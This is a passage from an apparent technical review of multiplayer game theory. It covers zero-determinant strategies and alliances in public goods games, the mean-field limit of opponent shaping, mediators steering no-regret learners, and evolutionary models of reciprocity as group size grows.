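| Fair | Irrelevant | 1 | The same as the player |
| Extortionate | D(0) | Between 0 and 1 | D(0) plus a fraction s of the player's surplus over D(0) |
| Generous | C(n−1) | Between 0 and 1 | C(n−1) minus a fraction s of the player's shortfall from C(n−1) |
| Equalizing | The player's choice, within limits | 0 | Exactly l |

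In a five-player public goods game with r = 3 and contributions of 10, everyone earns 20 a round if all contribute. If the other four always contribute, an extortionate player with slope s = 0.8 contributes 57% of the time and earns 21.7 a round, while each of the others earns 17.4. A generous player with the same slope keeps contributing as long as everyone else does. In Hilbe and colleagues' version, it still contributes with probability 0.4 after a round in which nobody did. If the others never contribute, the generous player loses 1.7 a round and each of them gains 2.6.

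Proportional tit-for-tat is fair in groups of every size, in the sense that a player using it earns the group's average payoff. It does not equalize payoffs among the other players, so an unconditional defector still earns more than an unconditional cooperator in the same group. The player's payoff also matches the average when everybody earns nothing, so fairness by itself does not produce cooperation.

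### How much a lone player can enforce

The player's probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, which limits its choice of l and s. Hilbe and colleagues prove that the set of enforceable relations shrinks as the group grows, in every game that meets their definition of a social dilemma. In the public goods game, a lone player's extortion factor, 1/s, can be at most

(n − 1)r / ((n − 1)r − n).

For r = 3 the limit is 1.71 with five players and 1.59 with ten, and it approaches 1.5 in very large groups.

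A lone player can extort a large group, but the most extortionate thing it can do is free-ride, which involves no reaction to anybody. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, list unconditional defection as a ZD strategy, and its slope is exactly the one at this limit. In the five-player game, the free-rider earned 24 and each contributor 14, a ratio of 1.71. A free-rider saves its contribution in a group of any size, so it keeps its advantage, but a lone player cannot use reciprocity to extract a larger one.

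*Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* also reports that a larger multiplier lowers the largest enforceable extortion factor. At a fixed marginal return of 0.8, this maximum is 1.16 for ten players and 1.01 for a hundred. But a larger multiplier strengthened the shaping term in the previous section's two-round game, so the maximum is a poor measure of how much a player can influence its co-players' learning.

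Equalizing is harder than extortion. A lone player can fix its co-players' average payoff only if n ≤ 2r/(r−1), which allows up to six players for r = 1.5, four for r = 2 and three for r = 3. With three players and r = 3, the game is no longer a strict dilemma because contributing has no net cost.

### What an alliance adds

Suppose that k players form an alliance and all use the same ZD strategy. Each ally enforces a relation with the average of its co-players, but k − 1 of those co-players are allies themselves. Adding up the k relations and separating allies from outsiders gives a relation between the two groups' average payoffs, with the same baseline l and an effective slope of

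(s(n − 1) − (k − 1)) / (n − k).

The table below applies this to ten players with r = 3 and contributions of 10. In the second column, every ally uses a slope of 0.8. The other columns give the most that an alliance of each size can enforce.

| Allies, k | Effective slope if s = 0.8 | Largest extortion factor | Average payoffs that the alliance can impose on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.59 | None |
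| 4 | 0.70 | 2.25 | None |
| 5 | 0.64 | 3 | 9 to 11 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 6 | 4.5 to 15.5 |
| 7 | 0.40 | Unbounded | 0 to 20 |

Extortion has no upper limit once the alliance's share of the group, k/n, reaches (r − 1)/r, which is two thirds here. For example, if six allies never contribute and the four outsiders always do, the pool of 40 becomes 120, so each ally gets 12 and each outsider is left with 2 after subtracting their contribution, a ratio of six. If seven allies never contribute, the three outsiders get back only 9 for every 10 they contribute. The outsiders then lose by contributing even if they all do it, so the allies can choose how much to give back and make their own gain as large a multiple of the outsiders' gain as they like.

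The critical share depends on r, not directly on group size. It is 3/8 for r = 1.6 and 7/8 for r = 8. If r grows in proportion to the group, as it does when the marginal return is fixed, the alliance must eventually include almost every player.

However, extortion isn't necessarily the best use of an alliance. Hilbe and colleagues simulated public goods games with seven players and r = 3. The outsiders played randomly drawn memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. Extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over the outsiders, and fair ones reduced inequality, but sufficiently large generous alliances earned the most. Fair and extortionate allies retaliate against outsiders who defect, which also hurts the other allies. The outsiders did not learn, so the simulations don't show how an alliance would change their behaviour.

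A large alliance can still have little control in the volunteer's dilemma, a snowdrift game with benefit b in which every volunteer bears the full cost c instead of a share of it. The alliance's extortion factor can't exceed b/(b − c), whatever its size. In a ten-player game with b = 1.5 and c = 1, the limit is 1.08 for a lone player, 1.29 for seven allies and 3 for nine. A single outsider who volunteers secures the benefit for the whole group, so even if the allies never volunteer, the outsiders together lose only c. An alliance can fix the outsiders' payoff only if it includes all but one player, and then only at b − c.

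### What one learner gains by cooperating

Against an extortionate alliance, the outsiders' average payoff rises and falls with the allies' average payoff. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that the outsiders' collective best reply is to cooperate in every round. But a naive learner changes only its own policy, and what is best for the outsiders together may not be best for any one of them. For example, when four players contribute and one defects, each contributor would gain by stopping.

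When the allies use proportional tit-for-tat, in the long run they contribute as often as the outsiders do on average, so the group's average contribution equals the outsiders' average. (The calculations in this part are the author's own.) If one of the n − k outsiders permanently contributes one more unit per round, and the other outsiders do not react, the group average rises by 1/(n − k). Every player receives r times the group average, so the outsider gets back r/(n − k) for the extra unit. The outsider therefore gains by contributing only if there are fewer than r outsiders.

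A lone player using proportional tit-for-tat in the five-player game raises the return on a co-player's contribution from 0.6 to 0.75 per unit. This weakens the incentive to free-ride but doesn't reverse it. With ten players and r = 3, it takes eight allies to reverse it, about as many as the seven that suffice for unbounded extortion. In larger groups the two thresholds diverge:

| Players, n | Multiplier, r | Allies needed for unbounded extortion | Allies needed to make contributing pay for a single outsider |
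|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 3 | 67 | 98 |
| 100 | 30 | 97 | 71 |

The last column matters more for a shaper. In the second row, an alliance of 67 can enforce a relationship between the payoffs of allies and outsiders, but each outsider still learns to defect. In the third row, an alliance of 71 can teach outsiders to contribute, even though it is far too small for unbounded extortion.

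The other ZD classes do no better. Among strategies with slopes between 0 and 1, fair ones react most strongly to outsiders' contributions, and the reaction falls to zero at the limit of extortion or generosity. Equalizing alliances are a particularly bad choice for a shaper because they fix the outsiders' average payoff, so one outsider can gain only at the expense of the others, which it does by defecting. Defection stops being advantageous only when there is a single outsider, but then its actions don't affect its payoff, so a naive learner has no gradient to follow.

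A shaper that can tell its co-players apart can instead copy one of them and ignore the rest. The chosen co-player then gets back 2r/n per unit contributed, or 1.2 in the five-player game, so it gains by contributing. With ten players and r = 3, three players who all copy the same co-player can motivate it to contribute, but they can motivate only one co-player at a time. Motivating every outsider at once takes eight. Copying one player equalises payoffs with that player, but it can't produce extortion. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) lets a player give its co-players different weights, and its conditions rule out extorting a single chosen co-player in a public goods game with three or more players. A bystander's contribution benefits the shaper and the chosen co-player equally, which breaks any relation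 that requires one to earn more than the other.

Cooperation is easier to sustain once nearly everyone reciprocates. Hilbe and colleagues derive when a ZD strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so that a player whose n − 1 co-players all use it can't gain by switching. In a public goods game, a generous strategy is an equilibrium if its slope is greater than (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 0.75 for five players and 0.89 for ten. Generous players must therefore come closer to proportional tit-for-tat as the group grows. Extortionate strategies with slopes below the same value are also equilibria, but everyone earns nothing when all players use them.

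This assumes that the allies stay together, but an ally may gain by leaving. Suppose that seven of the ten players form an alliance that uses proportional tit-for-tat, and that everyone is contributing 10 and earning 20. One ally leaves and stops contributing. The remaining six match the average contribution of the four outsiders, three of whom still contribute 10, so each ally reduces their contribution to 7.5. The player who left now earns 22.5, each remaining ally 15, and each outsider who still contributes 12.5. Hilbe and colleagues leave open how alliances form.

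### Games that end

Exact control over long-run averages requires an infinitely repeated game. Govaert and Cao consider games in which another round follows with probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). They prove that no strategy is exactly fair in such games, including proportional tit-for-tat, because the first round always carries some weight and a player must choose its first move before seeing what the others do. The error is small in long games, since a player using proportional tit-for-tat misses its co-players' average by at most c(1 − δ).

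Extortionate and generous strategies are still possible, but an extortionate player must start by defecting, because a co-player could otherwise exploit its first contribution, and a generous player must start by cooperating. The game must also be long enough. With ten players and r = 3, a slope of 0.8 requires about two expected rounds, a slope of 0.9 about five, and a slope of 0.99 about fifty. This requirement disappears at the limit of extortion, where the player always defects and so doesn't need later rounds in which to retaliate.

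Large groups also need longer games to sustain cooperation. By Govaert and Cao's formula, a generous strategy can be a Nash equilibrium only if δ is at least

(n − r)(n − 1) / ((n − 1)² + r − 1).

For r = 3, this is about four expected rounds in a group of ten and about 49 in a group of a hundred.

### When the others adapt

An incentive is useful to a shaper only if co-players follow it, and people do not always do so, even in two-player games. Hilbe and colleagues mention an experiment in which people cooperated twice as often with generous opponents as with extortionate ones, although full cooperation was their best reply to both. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that this difference largely disappeared as people learned, provided the game was long enough and they knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs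 ended up scoring more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Extortion also depends on the opponent yielding. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) summarises earlier work as finding that extortioners cancel out each other's advantage, and that a ZD player does best to offer an even split to an opponent that won't yield.

In evolutionary models, strategies compete in a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more. In the 2015 simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, players chose among unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation, proportional tit-for-tat, an extortionate strategy and a generous one, with r = 2. In groups of four, generous players couldn't invade a population of defectors on their own. Extortioners and proportional tit-for-tat players could, because they earn no less than the defectors around them, and generous players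 then took over. In groups of eight, only defectors and extortioners spread. This roughly matches the theory, which predicts that a generous strategy with the slope used here, 0.8, stops being an equilibrium above six players.

The decline also occurred when Hilbe and colleagues went beyond those five strategies and allowed every memory-one strategy. Average payoffs were close to the maximum in small groups and dropped in larger ones. Win-stay lose-shift, under which a player cooperates only if everyone made the same move in the last round, declined less than generosity did. The population spent over 20% of the time near that strategy in groups of fewer than five and 12% in groups of seven.

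Since r was fixed in both sets of simulations, the marginal return fell as groups grew, which could explain some of the decline. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, avoided this problem by keeping the marginal return at 0.75. They also used a faster way of computing payoffs, which let them study groups of ten. Generosity still declined as groups grew. Against unconditional defectors, generous players needed a population of at least 3 to dominate in groups of two, 5 in groups of three and 12 in groups of five. In groups of ten, defectors eliminated them at every population size from 10 to 1,000. The generous strategy had a slope of 0.91, barely above the 0.89 that a group of ten requires, so a strategy closer to proportional tit-for-tat might have lasted longer.

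Chen, Wu and Wang also derived a result that nearly describes naive learners. They considered a population in which everyone uses the same ZD strategy and asked which small change would raise one player's payoff. If the slope is above (n − 2)/(n − 1), a player gains by raising its baseline, and the population moves towards full generosity. Below that value, the population moves towards extortion, and payoffs fall to those of mutual defection. The slope doesn't change in either case, so a group of naive learners that could adjust only slope and baseline would learn to cooperate if it started out reciprocal enough, but would not learn to be more reciprocal.

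The closest of these models to opponent shaping is another simulation by Hilbe and colleagues, again with r = 2. One player kept a fixed strategy while the others took turns trying alternatives from the same list of five, and were more likely to keep those with higher payoffs. In small groups, the others tended to become cooperative if the fixed player used proportional tit-for-tat, extortion or generosity, and selfish if it always cooperated or always defected. Proportional tit-for-tat gave the fixed player the highest payoff.

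Once the group had eight players, the fixed player's strategy hardly affected the others' choices, except that they favoured unconditional defection if it always cooperated. But the marginal return also fell from 1 with two players to 0.25 with eight, so the simulation can't separate the effect of group size from that of weaker incentives. The adapting players also had an easier task than most learning agents, because three of the five strategies on their list were already reciprocal. They only had to choose reciprocity, whereas a naive learner that starts with random play would have to develop it in small steps.

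## Very large populations: what remains of influence in the mean-field limit

In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, one player's strategy hardly affected the others once the group had eight members. Markets and road networks have thousands or millions of members, and mathematicians usually analyse such populations with mean-field games, models in which the number of players goes to infinity. Huang, Malhamé and Caines and, independently, Lasry and Lions introduced these models in the mid-2000s, borrowing the idea from the physics of many-particle systems.

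### How a mean-field game works

*Learning in Mean Field Games*, a survey by Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), starts from an ordinary game with N players. Each player's reward depends on its own action and on the distribution of actions across the whole group. The players must be homogeneous, meaning that they all have the same reward function, and their interaction must be symmetric, meaning that rewards depend on how many others chose each action but not on who they were. As N goes to infinity, one player's effect on the distribution goes to zero, so the analysis can follow a single representative player who faces a distribution that it cannot change.

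In an equilibrium of this game, the representative player's policy is a best response to the distribution (optimality), and the distribution is the one that arises when everybody uses that policy (consistency).

One example in the survey is a beach with an ice cream stall. Everyone wants to be near the stall but away from the crowd, so the reward for a spot is minus its distance from the stall, minus the logarithm of the density of people there. If everybody lay down next to the stall, anyone would gain by moving away. At equilibrium all spots are equally good, so nobody can gain by moving. This happens when the density falls off exponentially with distance from the stall. If people pick spots at random according to this density, the same density results.

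In games with several time steps, the distribution changes as the players move, and the policy must be a best response to the whole sequence of distributions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the computation as a loop that solves one agent's problem against the current distribution, simulates a population that uses the solution, and repeats. An unmodified single-agent learning algorithm can do the first step, because the agent has no individual co-players to model.

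The survey also gives a mean-field prisoner's dilemma. If a share p of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 4p − 1 and a defector earns 4p. Defecting earns one point more at every p, so the only equilibrium is universal defection, where everyone earns zero. The average payoff is 3p, so everyone would earn 3 if all cooperated.

### How well the limit describes a finite group

Under suitable assumptions, a mean-field equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. If all N players use the mean-field policy, none can gain more than a small amount ε by switching, and ε goes to zero as N grows. For correlated equilibria, in which a coordinating device recommends a policy to each player, Muller, Elie and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/√N in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022).

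This guarantee doesn't rule out other equilibria of the finite game, possibly including some based on reciprocity. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2019), in *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games*, construct a game in which players can react to one another's past positions. Its mean-field version has a single equilibrium, but the set of equilibrium payoffs in the finite game stays large however many players there are. But when players observe only their own positions, the equilibria of the finite game converge to mean-field equilibria.

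The repeated public goods game shows how this can happen. Suppose r = 1.6 and everybody contributes until someone fails to, after which nobody ever contributes again. A player who stops gains at most one unit now and loses 0.6 in every later round, so full contribution is an equilibrium for patient players even in a group of a million. Full contribution is not an equilibrium in an infinite population, because one defection leaves the share of contributors unchanged and nobody can react to it.

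The finite equilibrium depends on every player noticing one missing contribution in a million. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, show that the discrepancy between finite and infinite populations disappears if players observe actions with noise, as long as the total noise doesn't vanish too quickly as the population grows. If each of 10,000 contributors accidentally misses a payment 1% of the time, about 100 payments are missing per round, give or take ten. A single deliberate defector adds one more, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The mean-field limit is therefore a better guide when players see only noisy totals than when they have exact public accounts.

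### What happens to the shaping term

In a very large population, LOLA's shaping term becomes small relative to the ordinary gradient on a player's own payoff. (The derivation is the author's own.) Suppose that each player's payoff is a smooth function of its own action and the population average, and that this function stays the same as the number of players, n, grows. A one-unit change in player i's action moves the average by 1/n, so i's influence on co-player j's learning step is at most of order 1/n. The effect of j's action on i's payoff is also at most of order 1/n. The shaping term sums the product of these two effects over n − 1 co-players, so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, while the ordinary gradient does not shrink.

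The look-ahead term generally remains, because it depends on how far the average will move when all the co-players learn, and many small steps in the same direction add up to a large one. A LOLA agent in a very large population can therefore still predict how the others will learn, but it can't influence their learning. A best-responding agent can treat the population's learning as given.

In the two-round public goods game from the section on gradient-based shaping, influence depended on whether r or the marginal return r/n stayed fixed as the group grew. The mean-field assumption corresponds to a fixed r, because a player's first-round payoff is then r times the average contribution minus its own contribution, the same function at every group size. With 1,000 players and r = 1.6, the shaping term is 0.00000256αδ, compared with 0.64αδ for two players. Without discounting, a player would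 gain by contributing only if the co-players returned, on average, 624 times what they had seen others give.

This term shrinks as 1/n², faster than the general argument requires. In this game, the average contribution doesn't affect a player's incentive to contribute. Player i can influence j's incentive only through the share of j's own contribution that comes back to j, and that share also shrinks as n grows.

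If the marginal return stays fixed instead, total payoffs grow with the group and there is no mean-field limit. Dividing all payoffs by n would create a limit, but the cost of contributing would also vanish. The shaping term doesn't shrink in these games, so mean-field results are not evidence that shaping fails in them. A lone shaper would still need help, since it would have to give back about 250 times what it saw others give at a marginal return of 0.8 among 1,000 players.

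Over any fixed number of learning steps, a single agent's effect on the average remains of order 1/n as long as payoffs and learning rules are smooth. A tipping point is a possible exception, because small differences grow there. If they doubled at every step, one agent's effect in a population of a million would become large after about 20 steps. But random variation in the others' behaviour is typically about a thousand times larger than the agent's initial effect and would grow just as fast, so the shaper could not rely on getting the result it wanted.

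### Large populations of LOLA agents

No published mean-field model appears to cover agents that shape one another's learning. The existing models assume simpler learners. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) describes a population of independent learners by the density of their internal parameters. In *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026), players average the crowd's past actions and respond to that average. Bauso and Norman (2018), in *Approachability in Population Games*, match every player with a new random opponent at each moment, and point out that this removes the strategic considerations of repeated play.

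The approximation results above are theorems, and the formula for LOLA's one-step shaping term shows directly that the term shrinks. The claim that trained shapers such as M-FOS would also lose their influence is an inference. Souly and colleagues suggest that shaping may not perform well in the limit, but they extrapolate from experiments with at most five players.

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) is the closest work. It simulates 200,000 agents, who are shuffled into random pairs at every step, and each pair plays a game once. Each agent keeps its own policy and updates it after every game, either as a naive learner or by LOLA's rule with the look-ahead term.

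In their stag hunt, hunting hare always gives a payoff of 1, and hunting stag gives s > 1 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Populations of naive learners settled on hare, while populations of LOLA agents settled on stag, the better of the two equilibria. But an individual agent almost never benefits from shaping its partner, because it has only a 1 in 199,999 chance of meeting the same partner in the next step. While fewer than 1/s of the population hunt stag, an agent that moves towards stag lowers its own expected payoff and raises its partners'. The LOLA population reached the better equilibrium because every agent followed the same rule, and a single LOLA agent among naive learners would probably just have received a lower payoff.

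The other two games gave less encouraging results. In Hawk-Dove, a contest over food in which two hawks injure each other, a LOLA agent trained against itself plays hawk 70% of the time, which is worse for both sides than the equilibrium. The large population split into near-pure hawks and near-pure doves, in proportions that matched the equilibrium. LOLA populations took longer than naive ones to stabilise. In rock-paper-scissors, naive learners split into three groups, each nearly always playing a single move, while LOLA agents all converged to choosing at random.

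Bouteiller and colleagues noticed that the population's average policy always ended near an equilibrium, even when the learning rule doesn't reach one in self-play. They attribute this to random matching. If the same pairs had played Hawk-Dove throughout, each pair would have ended up as one hawk and one dove.

### Large players, alliances and neighbours

Bouteiller and colleagues also found that enough LOLA agents in a mixed stag hunt population can move naive learners towards stag. An alliance that makes up a fixed share of the population keeps its influence on the average action as the population grows. If a fifth of all players raise their action by one unit, the average rises by 0.2, whether there are a hundred players or a million. With s = 3, stag is the better choice once more than a third of the population hunts it, so an alliance slightly larger than that can make stag the better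 choice for everyone else by always hunting it.

Two kinds of mean-field game allow such influence. Major-minor games have one large player and a mass of small ones. In leader-follower (Stackelberg) games, the large player commits first. *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies a leader-follower game. As the number of followers grows, their average converges by the law of large numbers, but the leader's state remains in each follower's equation as a separate term.

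A large player can affect everyone's payoff without changing what anyone learns. In the public goods game with r fixed, an alliance can match the average contribution, but contributing then raises an outsider's own payoff only if there are fewer than r outsiders. In a very large population, the alliance would therefore have to include almost everyone. The stag hunt is different because each player's best action depends on what the average player does.

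The alternative is to respond to each small player individually, but a large player may have too few actions to do this as the number of small players grows. Pesendorfer, Levine and Fudenberg, in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, study a large player facing many small ones whom it can tell apart. If the large player observes them with noise, and its number of available actions stays bounded as the number of small players grows, the equilibria converge to those of the game with infinitely many small players.

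Individual influence also survives when players interact only with a few neighbours. If a million players form fixed groups of four and play the public goods game only within them, each has as much influence on its three co-players as it would if nobody else existed. A shaper has no direct effect on the other 999,996 players. Its influence could spread further only if the groups overlapped and its neighbours passed on what they had learned, an indirect effect that LOLA's one-step formula omits. However, placing players on a network does not guarantee that individuals keep their influence. *Data-Driven Network LQG Mean Field Games with Heterogeneous Populations* (2026) combines network connections with different types of agent, but its model is still a mean-field game, in which each agent's influence is negligible.

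### Paying a finite group of learners

Steering avoids dilution because an outside party, usually called the mediator, pays each agent for its own actions. Most of the theory assumes no-regret learners. A learner has no regret if, over enough rounds, its average payoff is at most a vanishing amount below what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same behaviour by the others.

In the mean-field prisoner's dilemma, assuming that players are no-regret learners is enough to determine the outcome. A player loses one point, compared with always defecting, each time it cooperates, so a no-regret learner can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds, whatever algorithm it uses. If a mediator pays 1.1 points for each act of cooperation, the learner must instead cooperate in all but a vanishing share. Regret is calculated as if the others' behaviour were fixed, which is accurate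 in an infinite population but misleading against a tit-for-tat player, who would have reacted.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, an earlier version of which preceded the mean-field work described below, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) show how much a mediator must pay in a finite game. They assume that the target is already an equilibrium, as mutual stag hunting is, and that payments can't be negative. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mediator offers each player a small bonus α for playing its part of the target, plus one point if another player doesn't. Each player then does better by following the target whatever the others do. Once everyone follows it, the mediator owes only the bonus, and it can choose a smaller α for a longer game.

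If the players' regret grows as √T over T rounds, the average payment and the average distance from the target both shrink as T^(−1/4). The total payment must still grow without limit, because for any fixed budget Zhang and colleagues construct no-regret players who use it up and play the worse equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds. Steering is harder in games with several stages if the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make. The rate then slows to T^(−1/8), and the largest payment in a single round may have to grow with T.

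The bound also gets worse as the group grows. It depends on nR(T)/T, where R(T) is the limit on each player's regret. If R(T) is √T, a group of 1,000 needs 250,000 times as many rounds as a pair to get the same guarantee. This is partly because a round counts as fully on target only if all n players comply.

### Steering a population in an unknown game

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) extends steering to mean-field games in which the mediator doesn't know the rules. The number of agents is large but finite, and each agent has its own policy. Each round has H steps, and at each step an agent is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. The population's distribution can affect an agent's reward but not how the agent moves between states.

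Before each round, the mediator sets a payment for every action in every state, either publicly or in secret. These payments may depend on how the population then behaves. After the round, the mediator observes the distribution of states and actions, and the path and noisy rewards of one randomly chosen agent. It aims to maximise a known utility function of the distribution. The steering gap is the total utility lost compared with the best distribution that a single shared policy could produce, and the steering cost is the total payment per agent.

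The agents must have no adaptive regret, which means they do nearly as well as the best fixed policy over every interval of rounds, not just over the whole run. The mediator needs this stronger assumption because it changes its target as it learns, and agents that did well in earlier rounds could otherwise ignore the new payments for a while. Online gradient descent, a form of naive learning, satisfies the assumption with regret of order √T. If every agent satisfies it, so does the population's average behaviour. The mediator can therefore treat the whole population as one learner, and the number of agents doesn't appear in the bounds.

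Widmer and colleagues begin with a known game in which agents care only about the payments. The mediator pays more for actions that are less common than in the target distribution. Suppose there is one state and two actions, and the target is for everyone to contribute. When 60% contribute, the mediator pays each contributor 0.8 and the others nothing. When 90% contribute, it pays each contributor 0.2. The advantage of switching to the target equals the squared distance from it, so the incentive lasts until the population reaches the target, when the payments fall to zero.

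If the mediator doesn't know how actions lead from one state to another, it can't tell which distributions are possible. It can still choose a target policy and, in each state, pay more for the actions that agents use less often than the policy prescribes. To find a good policy, it keeps a set of models consistent with the paths it has seen, picks the model and policy with the highest predicted utility, and steers the population towards that policy. Either the policy is good, or the agents' paths provide new information about the game. The mediator changes its target only when the number of times it has observed some action in some state at some step has doubled, so it makes at most HSA log₂T changes.

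Finally, agents have rewards of their own, which the mediator also has to estimate. Its payments offset these rewards, and it deliberately estimates the rewards low, so it tends to pay too much rather than too little. The mediator must start with a class of possible reward functions that includes the true one.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Widmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | No regret over the whole run | No regret over every interval |
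| What the mediator knows in advance | The game and a limit on regret | The utility function and a class of possible reward functions |
| Target | An existing equilibrium | The best distribution under one shared policy |
| Average gap, if regret grows as √T | T^(−1/4), or T^(−1/8) if the mediator sees only actual moves in a game with several stages | T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors |
| Average payment | Vanishes | Vanishes if agents have no rewards of their own, otherwise approaches or falls below a baseline |
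| Effect of more players on the bound | Worse | None |

These are worst-case guarantees, and the convergence rates are slow. At a rate of T^(−1/4), reducing the average gap to a tenth of its size takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the agents played an equilibrium of the modified game in every round and had no rewards of their own, the rate would improve to T^(−1/2). If the mediator also had to learn its own utility function, the rate would fall to T^(−1/6). The bounds do not depend on population size, but cost is measured per agent, so the mediator's total cost grows with the population.

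In a social dilemma, the payments can't fall to zero, because agents would return to defecting. Widmer and colleagues therefore compare the cost with a baseline that tops up every action to the highest reward possible in the game. In the mean-field prisoner's dilemma, once everyone cooperates, this baseline pays each agent one point per round, exactly what the agent would gain by defecting. But while everyone is defecting, it pays each agent four points per round, although a bonus of slightly more than one point for cooperators would be enough. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist.

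A mediator that can also collect money could recover the cost. If it charged every agent 1.1 per round and paid 1.1 to each cooperator, everyone would learn to cooperate and earn 3, instead of earning nothing under universal defection. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* that incentives with an exactly balanced budget can make the social optimum the unique equilibrium in a class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Their planner and the one in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) both learn the agents' preferences from their equilibrium responses. Assuming that agents respond at equilibrium is stronger than assuming no regret, and it rules out agents that are still learning to play the game.

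## Group size and reciprocity: evolutionary models and experiments

A mediator can steer learners by paying each one for its own actions, but most groups have no mediator, so their members can only react to one another. Economists and biologists studied how well such reactions sustain cooperation in large groups long before anyone trained a shaper. In most of their models, reciprocity weakens as groups grow. Experiments with people are less consistent, partly because experimenters have enlarged groups in different ways.

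### Each member's share of the benefit

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a group divides the benefit of each contribution among its members, each contributor's share shrinks as the group grows, while the cost of contributing stays the same. Olson therefore expected large groups to fail where small ones might succeed.

This argument concerns what a contribution returns directly, so it would hold even if nobody reacted to anyone else. Powers and Lehmann (2016) treat reactions separately in *When is bigger better?*, a review of how helping evolves. They explain that a helpful act can also benefit the helper if others return enough of it later. They call the part returned responsiveness, and argue that it falls quickly as the group grows because each member must track more co-players. They conclude that reciprocity alone can't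 sustain cooperation in very large groups. This conclusion depends on what they consider realistic assumptions about information, and a group with complete public records might do better.

In this literature, responsiveness is the closest counterpart to a shaper's influence. But it measures how much co-players reciprocate under their existing rules, whereas a shaper tries to change those rules.

Olson's premise doesn't hold for every good, since some benefits grow faster than the number of helpers. Bark beetles can overcome a conifer's resin only if enough of them attack, so one more beetle helps a lot when the group is close to that number. Other benefits level off. A second sentinel, for example, is unlikely to double a group's chance of spotting a predator. Powers and Lehmann therefore expect the benefit of helping to peak at an intermediate group size for many goods.

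### Cooperating only if enough others do

In 1988 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled reciprocity in a repeated n-player prisoner's dilemma, played by groups of n formed at random from a large population. Reciprocators cooperate in the first round, and in later rounds only if enough of their co-players cooperated in the previous round. The other players always defect. Strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation.

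Reciprocators can't spread in this model while they are rare. As Schonmann and Boyd (2016) explain in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, a lone reciprocator among defectors loses payoff by cooperating in the first round, then stops cooperating and earns the same as the others, so it does worse overall. In a two-player game, a small chance of meeting another reciprocator can make up for this loss, because the two will cooperate for many rounds. In a larger group, several reciprocators have to end up together by chance for this to happen.

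The following example, which is the author's own, shows how common they have to be. Suppose that groups play a public goods game for 11 rounds, and that reciprocators keep contributing only as long as everyone does. If a share p of the population reciprocates, reciprocators earn more on average than defectors only if

pⁿ⁻¹ × 10(r − 1) > 1 − r/n.

The right-hand side is what a reciprocator loses by contributing in the first round. The left-hand side is its gain over the other ten rounds if everyone cooperates, multiplied by the chance that all its co-players are reciprocators. The table shows the smallest share of reciprocators that satisfies this condition. The last column shows the same threshold for reciprocators who continue as long as at least half the group, including themselves, contributes.

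| Players, n | Everyone must contribute, r = 1.6 | Everyone must contribute, marginal return 0.8 | Half must contribute, marginal return 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 3% | – |
| 4 | 46% | 21% | 1% |
| 10 | 80% | 52% | 10% |
| 40 | 95% | 83% | 26% |

When the marginal return is fixed, larger successful groups gain more, so the barrier is lower, but it still rises with n. In very large groups, chance differences between groups nearly disappear, so reciprocators must be about as common in the population as their own rule requires. Boyd and Richerson concluded that selection was unlikely to favour reciprocity in groups of more than about ten unless members were very closely related.

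A laxer rule makes it easier for reciprocity to start, but it also lets defectors invade. With ten players and the half rule, the population settles at about 71% reciprocators. Above that level, groups reach their quota without any one player's help so often that defecting yields a higher payoff. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* similarly reports that shrinking a group until every member must contribute to meet the quota makes cooperation easier. Enlarging the group with the same quota doesn't help, because each player's contribution is less likely to decide whether the quota is met.

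A naive learner among threshold reciprocators has the same problem. Its contribution changes what they do only if it tips the group over the threshold, and the less likely this is, the weaker its incentive to contribute. Graded reciprocators, such as players using proportional tit-for-tat, respond a little to every contribution. In a talk called *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa argued that Boyd and Richerson's conclusion was premature because it depended on the threshold. The results change significantly if players base how much they give on the average the others gave. Takezawa and Price (2010) published the model under the same title.

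Relatedness within groups can help reciprocity get started, because relatives tend to share a strategy. Earlier models by Boyd and his co-workers suggested that this effect shrinks quickly as groups grow. Schonmann and Boyd argue that those models underestimated the effect by leaving out clustering. If two members of a group share a strategy by descent, other members probably share it too, so the same average relatedness produces more groups with many cooperators.

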